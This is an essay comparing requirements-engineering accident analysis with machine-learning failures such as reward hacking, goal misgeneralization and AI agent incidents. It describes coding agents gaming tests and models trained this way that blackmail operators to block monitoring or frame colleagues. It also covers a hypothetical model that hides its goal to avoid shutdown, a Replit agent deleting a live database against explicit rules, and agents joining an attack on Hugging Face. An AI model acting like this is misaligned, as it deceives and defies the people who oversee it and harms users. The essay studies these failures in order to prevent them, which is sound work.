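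Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect with Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose parameters are public. They took 103 programming problems with wrong tests, adapted from ImpossibleBench, and rewarded the model for passing. They also hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. Then they tested the trained models in unrelated situations. In one, a model could use blackmail to stop its operators from installing a monitoring system. In another, it could frame a human colleague for breaking trading rules. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse overall than models trained on the same problems with the loopholes closed.

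The researchers then trained the model on the same tasks with the same rewards. The only change was an added sentence in its instructions about what the cheating meant, such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting. The model still learned to cheat, but it scored about the same for wider misbehaviour as models that had never learned to cheat.

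Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, suggested an explanation. If the instruction already leads the model to behave in the unwanted way, training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour, and the model may learn to behave that way only when it sees such an instruction. They tested only training on example answers, not reinforcement learning. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, modelled a reward that favours both a good trait and a bad one. In their analysis, the method works poorly if little of what the model learns under the altered instruction carries over to ordinary instructions, because the good trait is then lost too.

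The 2026 follow-ups show that the remedy is still limited. Jose and Stastny tried to give the model the same reassurance before the reward training, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as useful to developers looking for weaknesses. The model came to speak favourably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than the models that had not seen the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, against 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. The researchers suspected that the documents had strengthened the model's association between cheating and bad behaviour. A model's statements about a behaviour are therefore poor evidence of what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

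*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also found that altered instructions worked better than preparing the model beforehand. Some of the prepared models' misbehaviour depended on the format of the question and increased when researchers added instructions to the question. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tests a related idea in two small experiments, using labels that describe the evaluation to try to change what a model learns from weak feedback.

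Jose and Stastny report that a replication by the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable improvement from inoculation prompting on the models it tested. Their own result comes from one model and one set of tasks. Anthropic acknowledges that it can be hard to choose an effective instruction in advance and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect. But one clear case is enough to show that the reward alone does not determine what a model learns.

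### The case for a requirements flaw

CoinRun can be put in the same form as the accidents:

- R: the agent collects the coin, wherever it is.
- S: the agent earns close to the full reward on the training levels.
- K: an agent that does this will also collect the coin in other levels.

The agent satisfied the specification S, and the requirement R would follow if the domain assumption K were true. K was false, so the error was a requirements flaw. On this account, the specification includes the training levels as well as the reward. The coin was always at the end of those levels, so training on them could not distinguish the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end.

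When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in a few training levels and left the reward unchanged, the resulting agent had a different goal. Adding a sentence to the instructions had a similar effect in Jose and Stastny's experiment. If changing the levels or instructions changes what the system learns to do, then the levels and instructions are as much a part of the specification as the reward is.

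The 2018 paper that first described the game states the goal as to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". This assumes that the coin is at the end, which was true of every level in the original game. An agent that runs to the end of those levels meets this goal. Langosco and colleagues tested such an agent in levels where the assumption no longer held, much as the Ariane 5 project put the Ariane 4 software on a rocket with a different trajectory.

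Armstrong and colleagues' attempt to solve the problem suggests that little information was missing. Their method used 50 of the new levels, without any rewards, to produce two candidate goals. A person could then choose between them by picking one of two pictures. After this choice and some further training, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. The method is proprietary and the lead author's company promotes it, so the figure needs independent confirmation. But it is plausible that one answer from a person could settle which goal was meant, and requirements engineers ask for this sort of answer.

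One can use this argument to blame the training situations for any failure in a new situation, by saying that the developers should have included that situation in training. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that learns to schedule a user's social life before a pandemic and goes on booking restaurants during it. Its developers would have had to think of varying whether there was a pandemic, along with countless other facts that did not change during training. Leveson's claim about incomplete requirements has the same weakness, since no failure could count against it.

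### The case for an implementation error

One can instead take the reward rule itself as the specification. In every possible level, it awards 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the goal "correctly specified" in this sense. An agent that runs past the coin earns nothing and so departs from a correct specification, which is by definition an implementation error.

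Langosco and colleagues distinguish the two machine-learning failures in the same way. A system that exploits a misspecified reward scores highly on it, while a system with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. Shah and colleagues distinguish the objective the designers have in mind, the objective they use for training, and the objective that best describes what the system does. These correspond roughly to R, S and the program. They treat goal misgeneralization as a mismatch between the last two, which is where an implementation error would be. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly describes it as a model drawing "incorrect general lessons" from its training data, which puts the fault in the model.

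The agent that followed the anti-expert fits this account better than the CoinRun agent does, because it received penalties as it went wrong and did not change its behaviour.

However, the training procedure received only the points the agent earned in the levels it played, not the reward rule itself. A rule that rewarded reaching the end of the level would have given almost exactly the same points in those levels. The Mars Polar Lander programmers were in a similar position, since they never received the 40-metre rule. If we judge the training procedure by what it was given, as we judged the programmers, it did its job, which was to find a program that scored well on the training levels.

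Testing against the specification would also have missed the fault if the testers had used only levels like the training ones, however many they ran. To find it, somebody had to think of moving the coin. Deciding which unfamiliar levels matter is validation, because it means asking what assumptions the training relied on. A defender of the implementation account could still call the test itself verification, because the reward rule covers levels with moved coins.

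### Many programs with the same score

A more radical objection is that the question has no answer, because many programs fit the training data equally well. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it could produce many different models that perform equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data.

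Researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training. The classifiers performed almost identically on the standard test, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated versions of the same images, the average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, about 20 times as much. Developers could predict almost nothing from the standard test about which classifiers would do best on the pixelated images. The researchers found a similar problem in models that detect eye disease, whose accuracy varied more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data.

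*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the point formally. It assumes that two goals lead to the same best behaviour in every training situation, and that training may return any capable agent that behaves best in those situations. Training may then return an agent that pursues the wrong goal, and that agent will do badly wherever the goals diverge. On this view, the specification allowed both agents and training produced one of them, so neither the specification nor the program is at fault.

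But specifications for ordinary software also allow many programs. Thousands of different programs could satisfy a specification that says when a door lock must open. This does no harm if K and S together guarantee R, because then every program that satisfies S will bring about R. If some programs satisfy S without bringing about R, then K and S do not guarantee R, which is a requirements flaw. So underspecification is one way S can be inadequate, and it does not remove the distinction.

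When a specification leaves gaps, something else fills them. A programmer writing a coin-collecting agent would know that the coin mattered, even if every example had it in the same place. A training procedure lacks that background knowledge, so the gaps are filled by its inductive biases, which are tendencies to arrive at some solutions rather than others. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour substitutes for the real goal that are simpler to detect or that give more frequent feedback.

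These tendencies can be surprisingly stable. D'Amour and colleagues' classifiers varied with the random seed, but the CoinRun agents consistently went right. In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. Engineers can learn about a stable tendency and write it down as a domain assumption, just as they can for a landing-gear sensor. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether an agent's training can be used to predict its behavior in unfamiliar environments. It covers more than 100 ways of training an agent, each tested in over 250 such environments.

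### Which cases are requirements flaws

The formula alone would make every case a requirements flaw, because good scores on a finite number of training levels never guarantee good behaviour on all others. The narrower test used for Ariane 5, based on what the programmers had been told, is more useful. The equivalent test for a learning system is whether anything in its training distinguished the intended goal from the one it learned.

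| Case | Did anything in training distinguish the goals? | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, coin always at the end | No | Requirements flaw |
| Agent that follows its partner | No, the partner was always right | Requirements flaw |
| Yellow line or yellow gem | No | Requirements flaw, if the designers wanted lines |
| Maze, cheese at varying spots near the corner | Yes, but weakly | Between the two |
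| Monsters and shields | Yes | Closer to an implementation error |
| Arithmetic with no unknowns | Yes, in the instructions | Closer to an implementation error |

The last two cases come from Shah and colleagues. In the monster game, an agent earned points for collecting apples and lost them when monsters caught it, and it could pick up shields for protection. Researchers trained it on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present. In longer games, the agent destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Its training rewards had distinguished the two, since it was sometimes rewarded for an apple and never for a shield. Agents trained on games of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem.

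The arithmetic case involved Gopher, a language model that learned the task from a prompt rather than from rewards. The prompt contained an instruction to give the answer once the value of every variable was known, and ten examples, each with exactly two unknown variables. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, the model responded, "What's 6?" The instruction covered this case, although the examples didn't. A programmer given the same instruction and examples would have made an implementation error by writing a program that responded this way.

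The yellow line example shows why designers have to set the requirement before anyone can judge the agent's choice. Langosco and colleagues call that choice a failure only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines. Nobody had decided whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent could not have chosen wrongly. Leaving that undecided is an ordinary requirements flaw.

"Requirements flaw" is therefore the better classification for CoinRun. The case is less clear when a few training levels have a misplaced coin. Some agents might still run past the coin despite evidence against doing so in their training, and those failures look more like implementation errors. How much evidence is enough depends on both the learning algorithm and the data. Misplacing the coin in 2% of levels made a great difference in CoinRun, but a small change in the cheese's position did little in the maze, so a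 reviewer can't classify such a failure from the specification alone.

Shah and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system for which the test is unhelpful. The system has an undesired goal but behaves as its developers intend throughout training, because it knows enough to predict that they would shut it down if it acted on that goal. Nothing in the training distinguishes it from a system with the intended goal, so this is a requirements flaw by the test. But adding more training situations would not repair the flaw, because the system would behave well in those too. Shah and colleagues suggest examining the model's internal computation, so that developers can select models that give good answers for good reasons. They add that a deceptive model might learn to defeat these methods as well.

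## Where the accidents and the machine-learning failures match and differ

The table compares the four accidents with three failures in machine-learning training. The last column lists what people changed afterwards or, for Ariane 5, what the inquiry board recommended.

| Case | Where someone stated the intended behaviour | Where it was lost | Would a check against the written specification have caught it? | Remedy |
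|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw landing | No published statement | In the assumption that both struts compress once the aircraft is down | No | Logic that removes part of the lift at touchdown, by an informal account |
| Mars Polar Lander | System requirements of 1996 | On the way to the software requirements | Not against the software requirements, but yes against the system requirements | One line of code that resets the flag |
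| Ariane 5 | Ariane 4's requirements for the unit | In the move to a rocket whose flight path the specification left out | No | Switch the alignment function off after lift-off |
| Cruise robotaxi | No published rule for a person under the car | In a collision rule that relied on the tracked position | No, as far as the public record shows | A software update, with no published details |
| Coding agents | The bug report or written task | In the tests that stand in for it | Not against the tests, but often against the written task | Hidden tests or a way to stop and ask, which reduce cheating |
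| GPT-4o update | The Model Spec | In the weights of the reward signals | Yes, but no release test measured flattery | Return to an earlier version, itself too sycophantic |
| CoinRun | The reward of 10 points for the coin | In training levels that all had the coin at the end | Only on levels with the coin moved | Random coin positions in some training levels |

The closest match between the accidents and the training failures is that programmers and training procedures both worked from something narrower than what people wanted, and routine checks often compared the result with that same narrow thing. The Mars lander's testers checked the software against its requirements, and OpenAI's A/B tests measured much the same approval that the thumbs signal had rewarded.

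For the Mars lander, the coding agents, GPT-4o and CoinRun, a fuller statement of the intended behaviour existed, and comparing the system with it could have exposed the fault. For Warsaw and Cruise, no such statement is public, and perhaps nobody wrote one. Writing one would have required someone to think of a banked landing or a person under the car.

The remedies match less well. Engineers could repair the lander's program with one line, whereas the changes to learned systems mostly made bad behaviour less frequent. A learned model has no faulty instruction that a programmer can find and change.

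These seven cases are in the table because they are well known or well documented. They can show how such failures happen, but not how often.

### Two versions of the comparison

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) makes the most direct use of Leveson's finding, applying seven lessons from her book *Engineering a Safer World* to AI. One is that nearly all serious accidents involving software "can be traced to requirements flaws, not coding errors". Dobbe argues that an objective function combines many dangerous situations into one number without stating any of them. Training on it can make a bad output less likely but cannot rule one out. Designers should therefore expect the model to fail and limit the damage with constraints on the whole system, including the people who operate it.

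Dobbe illustrates this with the 2016 death of a Tesla driver in Florida, whose car was on Autopilot and did not brake for a truck crossing the highway. US investigators found that the system could not identify a crossing truck and that its design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe concludes that the developers must either make such situations detectable or restrict the system to places where its errors cannot create a hazard. The second option works even if nobody improves the vision model. A rule that keeps a robotaxi still after it has probably hit someone is the same kind of remedy.

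Dobbe chose his cases to illustrate the lessons and did not count accidents, so he applies Leveson's claim about programmed software to AI without testing whether it holds there. He also wrote that large language models were unsafe by design, partly because developers struggled to impose reasonable safety requirements on them. Developers have since published such requirements, but the GPT-4o update showed that a published rule helps little if no release test checks whether the model follows it.

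Two more recent papers belong to this tradition. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report, relying mainly on Leveson's work. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common measure of a classifier's accuracy, draws lessons for AI from earlier disasters.

Another version of the comparison treats the training objective as a specification. In 2018, Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the same division. It says specification concerns making a system's behaviour match its designer's intentions, robustness concerns keeping the system within safe limits in unfamiliar settings, and assurance concerns whether human operators can analyse and understand it.

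Requirements engineers would call both the boat race and CoinRun requirements flaws, because each depended on a false domain assumption. Under the three-way division, however, the boat race is a specification problem, while CoinRun looks like a robustness problem because the failure appeared only in unfamiliar levels. Warsaw would also count as a robustness problem, since the braking logic worked in ordinary landings. The three-way division is useful for deciding what kind of research to do, but it obscures that someone had a false belief about the world in all three cases.

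The computer scientist Christian Kästner titled an essay *Machine Learning is Requirements Engineering*. One argument for that claim is that people collect examples when they cannot write down the rule. A developer who could specify exactly which pixels make up a pedestrian would not need to train a model to recognize one. The examples then partly serve as a requirements document, and they can be incomplete in the same way. The Carnegie Mellon University slides *Model Correctness and Accuracy* separate measuring how well a model predicts from asking what "correct" means when there is no specification.

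Dobbe would have developers look beyond the model, while under the other version they would look at the objective and the data. The Cruise case supports Dobbe, because the company's rule could have protected the pedestrian whatever the tracker reported. CoinRun supports the other version, because it had no operators or institutions around it and its failure came entirely from the training levels.

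Safety engineers discussed the comparison on a mailing list as early as November 2018. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, noted that DeepMind's safety blog described the problem as a gap between the "ideal" and the "revealed" specification. He added that the problem was not restricted to machine learning, or even to software. Ladkin objected that the work described as "AI safety" made no connection to harm to people or damage to things, which is what safety usually means. His objection is fair in the case of a boat that drives in circles. A misspecified reward leads to an accident only if the trained system can harm people or damage things, so the comparison with Warsaw or Ariane 5 holds only where there is a hazard as well as a bad objective. Another participant, Olwen Morgan, answered that engineers must learn what can go wrong with AI before they can devise countermeasures.

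### Whether a system's own goals are a separate problem

The main objection to the comparison is that a learned system may acquire goals, which would make it a different kind of problem from software with a missing requirement. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists monitoring and access control as measures that can limit harm "even if the model is misaligned". Dobbe also wants protection outside the model, but he expects the model to make mistakes. DeepMind's wording also covers a model that works well but pursues something its developers do not want.

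The argument for treating this separately starts from how the system responds to correction. The Mars lander's software did nothing to protect its faulty flag, and any engineer who noticed the fault could have removed it. Shah and colleagues described a hypothetical system that behaves well only so that its developers leave it alone. That system would protect its goal, and a better-written requirement would not solve that.

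The reply is that the unwanted goal must still have a source, and by the test used for CoinRun that source may well be a requirements flaw. But the dissenters' practical point still stands, because requirements engineers assume that the product will not work against the people who inspect it, and none of the four accidents tests that assumption.

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) sorted 199 incidents in which an AI agent caused harm or served an attacker by acting through a tool, such as a command line or a mailbox. In 72 of them the harm occurred outside demonstrations and tests, and 62 of those involved no attacker. The researchers found that in these 62 cases the agents did what their task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test database shared with the live website. These failures are much closer to the Warsaw accident than to an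 AI pursuing a hidden goal.

Goal overreach, a category for agents that left their assigned scope, is nearer to what the dissenters have in mind. It covers 27 of the 199 incidents, and 21 of those took place in developers' own evaluation environments. Ten of the 27 are among the 72 incidents with real-world harm, so at least four of those ten began in an evaluation.

The best-known escape from an evaluation is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Wang and colleagues, OpenAI agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat, and about 700 agents eventually joined the attack without any human attacker directing them. The agents can be described as pursuing a goal nobody gave them, or as pursuing a score they could not earn honestly. The two descriptions suggest different remedies, and the behaviour alone does not show which is right. A system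 that successfully hides its goal is also unlikely to appear in news reports.

### Training searches for gaps

A gap in ordinary software matters only when a situation arises that the software doesn't handle. The A320's braking logic was inadequate for every fast, banked landing, but such landings were rare, and nothing in the software made them more common. Engineers rely on this when they judge a problem too unlikely to justify a fix.

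Training removes that protection when the gap earns a higher score. Suppose a coding agent's first attempts include a shortcut that passes the tests without solving the task, and that this happens once in a million answers. Suppose also that each round of training multiplies the odds of the shortcut, compared with everything else the agent might do, by 1.1. The odds after t rounds are

10⁻⁶ × 1.1ᵗ

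| Rounds of training | Share of answers that use the shortcut |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 100 | 1.4% |
| 145 | 50% |
| 200 | 99.5% |

A developer who checked a few dozen answers after 100 rounds would probably see nothing wrong. These numbers are invented, and real training can reinforce only answers the model has produced. But a shortcut that the model takes once in a million attempts would appear about ten times in ten million, and each success would make the next more likely. A flaw's rarity at the start of training is therefore a poor guide to how common it will be at the end.

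The engineers on the 2018 mailing list saw the resemblance to their own work. Dariusz Walter looked through a database of such cases and found that the AI systems had followed the explicit rules. In his view, they had exposed gaps in those rules and in the simulated environments. He imagined a safety requirement written in terms of a thermal sensor, which a system could satisfy by keeping a dead person at the right temperature. Stating a requirement in terms of a signal posed the same danger with the A320's struts, but here a search would look for a case where the signal doesn't match the fact. Matthew Squair compared the problem to "The Monkey's Paw", a story in which wishes come true in ways the wisher never wanted. He recalled Leveson's advice to judge safety against what people want, because a specification can always be wrong.

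Ordinary systems also face some search of this kind. Attackers look for gaps in commercial software, and people who operate equipment gradually use up its safety margins. Dobbe cites the safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, who found that organizations drift towards higher risk in predictable ways, especially under pressure to cut costs. Lufthansa's speed allowance for windshear may be a small example, although it was meant to improve safety rather than save money. Machine-learning training differs mainly in being faster and more persistent. An airline changes its procedures over years and may stop when something alarming happens, whereas a training run tries millions of variations and stops only when the developers end it.

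This difference applies to reward misspecification and hardly at all to goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent gained nothing by running past the coin, and on the new levels it lost points for it. No search for higher reward led it to do this. Like Ariane 5's reused software, it kept its old behavior in a new setting. Goal misgeneralization is therefore closer to the classic accidents than reward misspecification is, even though it looks less like a bug in the objective.

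### Checking a model that nobody wrote

Engineers can check a program against its specification by testing it, reading it or proving that it complies. With a learned model, usually only testing works at any scale, and showing that failures are rare takes many tests. If a system fails on a fraction p of cases, the probability that n random tests all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester therefore needs about 3/p tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p. For a rate of one in 100,000, that means about 300,000 tests, and the result holds only if the test cases resemble those in actual use.

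Testing can't cover every case in ordinary code either. Leveson wrote in Communications of the ACM that an aircraft collision-avoidance system had an estimated 10⁴⁰ possible states, too many to test one by one. She also pointed out that self-driving cars had passed billions of cases in simulators and still had accidents on real roads, because a simulation includes only what its designers thought of.

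With code, though, engineers can reason about cases they have not tested. Someone who reads the Mars lander's program can see that nothing resets the flag, without simulating a landing. Reading a model's billions of parameters doesn't provide that kind of evidence, since no individual number means "the coin" or "a person under the car". In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) apply the principles of classical assurance to AI and hold that testing alone is insufficient. According to CSET, aircraft designers can use control theory to guarantee an extremely low chance of failure, but machine learning has no comparable method.

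Some researchers want to restore the stronger kind of check. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. In the formula K, S ⊢ R, the world model serves as K, and the description of acceptable effects is a formal version of R. Any guarantee from the verifier depends on the accuracy of the world model. A proof about the A320 would have succeeded if the model had included the false belief about the struts. Leveson is more pessimistic, because she holds that complete discrete mathematical models of complex physical systems do not exist.

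The difference is smaller for individual outputs than for the model as a whole. People can check a single output by counting the syllables in a haiku or running an agent's code on new inputs, but such checks cannot show that the model will never flatter a user or fake a fix. For much of what developers want from a chatbot, such as candid but kind advice, people would also disagree about whether a given answer met the specification, so even a complete list of outputs would not show whether the model met it.

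The distinction between requirements flaws and implementation errors is harder to apply to learned models. A model's departure from its instructions looks like an implementation error, but the repair is usually to change the objective, the data or the instructions. Anyone who classified these failures by their repair, as Lutz and Mikulski did with spacecraft, would find almost no implementation errors.

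### How checking changes the mix of errors

Leveson's observation that accidents come from requirements may partly reflect how thoroughly aerospace engineers check code. This is an inference, but it rests partly on her own point that testing can show only whether software is consistent with its requirements. If checking removes coding errors but leaves requirements flaws, most of the remaining errors will be requirements flaws, whatever the original mix.

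Suppose a project begins with 100 dangerous coding errors and 20 dangerous requirements flaws, and that its reviews always catch 20% of the flaws.

| Share of coding errors removed | Coding errors left | Requirements flaws left | Requirements share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 16 | 24% |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 44% |
| 95% | 5 | 16 | 76% |

The developers make the same mistakes in every row, and only the checking differs. If real projects behave like this, a finding from heavily checked spacecraft software may not hold for software that is checked less. The National Research Council's finding that most reported security vulnerabilities are implementation errors is consistent with this, but attackers' choice of which vulnerabilities to look for could also explain it.

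For AI systems, the share of failures attributed to requirements flaws could rise or fall. Weak checking should leave more departures from instructions in the finished model, which would lower the share. But without a precise specification, a failure can't be classed as a departure from one, so analysts will tend to blame the objective or the data, which could by itself raise the share. Only counts of actual incidents could show which effect is larger.

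### What the incident counts can show

No count supports the claim that requirements flaws are the main cause of AI incidents. Researchers have sorted hundreds of incidents by cause, but their categories do not separate cases where the requirement was wrong from cases where the model failed to meet a correct requirement.

The catalogue by Wang and colleagues comes closest. Its incidents first appeared in reports between January 2025 and October 2026.

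| Root cause | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction (the agent obeys text planted by an attacker) | 82 | 2 |
| Unchecked authority (a high-impact action without a limit or confirmation) | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target (the wrong database, file, recipient or amount) | 25 | 23 |
| Untrusted component (a malicious or altered tool or package) | 21 | Not given |
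| Instruction disregard (the agent breaks an explicit rule) | 8 | 7 |
| Fabrication, failure escalation and manipulation | 9 | Not given |

One could read this as support for Leveson. Unchecked authority resembles a missing requirement, and a wrong target often involves a false assumption about the environment. These two categories account for 44 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, or 61%. Instruction disregard, the clearest case of departing from a correct specification, accounts for seven, or 10%.

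But that reading depends on how one interprets the labels. An agent that deletes the wrong database may have misread clear instructions, in which case the error was its own. When a report named several causes, the researchers recorded the one closest to the agent's decision, so they labeled a deletion "wrong target" even if the task had been unclear. This rule leaves many requirements flaws out of the counts.

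In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database, and no single label covers everything that went wrong. The agent broke an explicit rule, since the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. It also had unchecked authority, because it held credentials for the live database. The report blamed a design decision, the sharing of that database between development work and the live site. Johnson and Holloway's objection to single labels for the Launceston engine shutdown applies equally here.

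The labels are also uncertain. Two language models labelled the 253 collected incidents from summaries of the reports, and a third settled the 134 on which they disagreed about something. When a model relabelled the 72 real-world incidents without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same root cause for 55 of them and a different one for 17, which is more than the number of incidents labelled as instruction disregard. The catalogue also leaves out incidents that can be reproduced only by training a model and those in which no agent acted through a tool, so it would exclude most of the machine-learning failures that concern training objectives, including the GPT-4o update.

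De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) reported a higher figure in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They attributed 179 of 214 workplace incidents, or 83.6%, to AI systems with traits that workers did not want. That sounds like Leveson's "virtually all", because requirements engineers try to prevent gaps between what workers need and what they get.

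The researchers asked 202 workers which of two opposite traits, such as imaginative or practical, an AI system should have for a particular task. A language model then read news reports of each incident and judged whether the system had shown the unwanted trait and whether the incident would still have happened with the other one. The most common mismatch, found in 58.8% of the cases where a task went wrong in this way, was a system that was "basic" when workers wanted it to be "precise". Almost any wrong answer lacks precision, and a right answer would have prevented almost any incident that a wrong one caused. The method would therefore count a system as misaligned even if its specification was perfect and the system failed to follow it. The researchers tested no other cause, so the 83.6% figure cannot show that trait mismatches matter more than other causes.

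Their next step comes closer to separating the two kinds of error. They also asked 197 developers which traits they would prefer, and attributed a case to developers if those preferences differed from the workers'. In terms of the formula, the workers' preferences stand for R and the developers' for S. Where the two groups agreed and the system still had the unwanted trait, something went wrong after the design. The groups disagreed in 293 cases and agreed in 85, or 78% and 22%, although the study's text gives 73.6% and 26.4%. By either set of figures, most cases count as requirements errors. However, the developers surveyed may not have built any of the systems involved, so their answers are weak evidence of what the systems' designers intended.

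Other collections sort incidents more by what happened than by why. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) gave each of 1,331 incidents involving children one primary failure mode, defined as the mechanism most directly implicated in the harm. Like the rule about the agent's decision, this favours the last step before the harm over an earlier omission. *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) had two people sort 874 incidents independently and let them assign more than one category to each, which suits this purpose better. But its categories came from interviews with developers about AI failures and were not designed to separate requirements from implementation.

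The incident databases may bias the comparison, because most of their entries come from the news, which seldom includes a system's requirements. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) argues that the AI Incident Database, which took aviation's incident reporting as its model, inherited a focus on implementation failures and so encourages readers to look for technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (2022), a scheme for labelling that database, defines failure causes as technical reasons. Yet aviation is one of the fields in which Leveson says accidents come from flawed requirements.

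*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes incident analysis as still "nascent" in AI safety. Better categories would help, but analysts would also need documents that developers keep private, such as the reward signals, the instructions and the results of tests before release. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse incidents when the reports stay inside the company. It adds that European law now requires companies whose AI systems pose a systemic risk to report serious incidents, and that a draft of the accompanying Code of Practice added a root cause analysis to the reports. Those reports go to the authorities, so researchers could use them for a count only with the authorities' permission.

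## What requirements engineering offers to those who set AI objectives

A developer who has to choose an objective now cannot wait for incident counts. Requirements engineers have methods for finding missing or false statements before a system causes harm, and most of these methods need only a written account of what the system should do. An invented online shop can show what each method finds. The shop uses a language model agent to handle refund requests, and the agent can read order records, write to customers and send payments.

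- R: every customer with a right to a refund gets the right amount once, and nobody else gets one.
- S for the agent at work: pay if the carrier scanned the returned parcel within 30 days of delivery, and if there is no scan, ask the customer to wait.
- S for the agent's training: one point for each case that closes without a complaint.
- K: a scanned parcel contains the goods, and the agent decided correctly if nobody complained.

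### Cases that no rule covers

Leveson and her colleagues began studying incomplete requirements in the mid-1980s. *Software requirements analysis for real-time process-control systems* (Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, 1991) sets out criteria for finding errors in requirements, with particular attention to ambiguity and to how software copes with the unexpected. There were 26 criteria at first and later nearly 60, according to *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (Leveson, 2000). The criteria concern software that controls physical processes, but many apply to any software that reacts to events.

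*Completeness, Robustness, and Safety in Real-Time Software Requirements Specification* (Jaffe and Leveson, 1989) treats each requirement as a condition paired with an output. Its central criterion is that the conditions together cover every possible case. Suppose a shop's AI agent has a rule to pay a refund if the carrier scanned the returned parcel within 30 days, and a rule to wait if the carrier has not scanned it. The agent has no rule for a parcel scanned on day 31, so it has to improvise, perhaps differently for each customer. The paper also requires a response for input that never arrives. Under the shop's rules, a customer whose parcel the carrier lost before scanning it would wait forever.

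Robyn Lutz, who studied the errors on Voyager and Galileo, rewrote the criteria as 16 plain-English questions. The list circulates as Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues' *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*. Six of the questions, reworded here, reveal gaps in the shop's instructions.

| What the engineers should check | Gap in the refund agent's instructions |
|---|---|
| A response to values outside the normal range | The order record shows a price of zero |
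| A response when an expected input does not come | The payment system sends no confirmation, and the agent pays again |
| A response to input that comes when it shouldn't | The carrier scans a return for an order that the shop has already refunded |
| A time limit on the validity of each input | The agent relies on yesterday's copy of the order record |
| Use of all the data that the software receives | Some records carry a "disputed payment" mark that no instruction mentions |
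| A comparison of the actual effect with the expected one | Nobody checks that the money arrived |

Gaps like these also occur in software that has been checked far more carefully. Atherton (2005), in *System Theoretic Framework for Assuring Safety and Dependability*, an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, compared the criteria with incidents at an aircraft-engine company. In one, the two computers controlling an engine started up at different times during a test on the aircraft. They commanded the maximum fuel flow, which caused a brief fireball at the back of the engine, and the pilot's shutdown command then failed to close the fuel valve. The software had already passed extensive checks. Atherton found about seven requirements errors in the affected part, only two of them new in that version. One was the same kind of gap as the late parcel. The software could enter a test mode if the engine's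 core was not turning, but the requirements did not specify a response if the core was turning.

Only part of the checklist applies to the agent. Engineers should also check that the same input always leads to the same path through the code, which can't be guaranteed when a language model picks its words partly at random. The shop could accept some variation in how the agent writes to customers, but it would do better to have ordinary code decide whether to pay.

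Rules that cover every case may still be the wrong rules. A third rule, to refuse parcels returned after 30 days, would close the gap in the logic. But the agent would then wrongly refuse a customer who returns faulty goods on day 40 and has a legal right to a refund. Jaffe and Leveson's criteria check for what they called internal completeness. They acknowledged that no such check can show whether engineers have found the basic requirements. Someone who doesn't know an autopilot's purpose, for example, cannot tell whether its specification should cover the throttle.

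### What could defeat each goal

A rule can also cover every input and still depend on a false belief about what the input means. For example, a scan that arrives on time and in the right format may come from an empty box. Obstacle analysis is a method for finding such cases. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier observe that first drafts of goals and assumptions are usually too ideal. Their examples include a journal that expects every review back within four weeks and an ambulance service that expects a vehicle to set out promptly for every incident.

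An obstacle is an undesirable but possible condition that prevents a goal from being achieved. For a goal G and an obstacle O, in the notation used for the accidents:

O, K ⊢ ¬G

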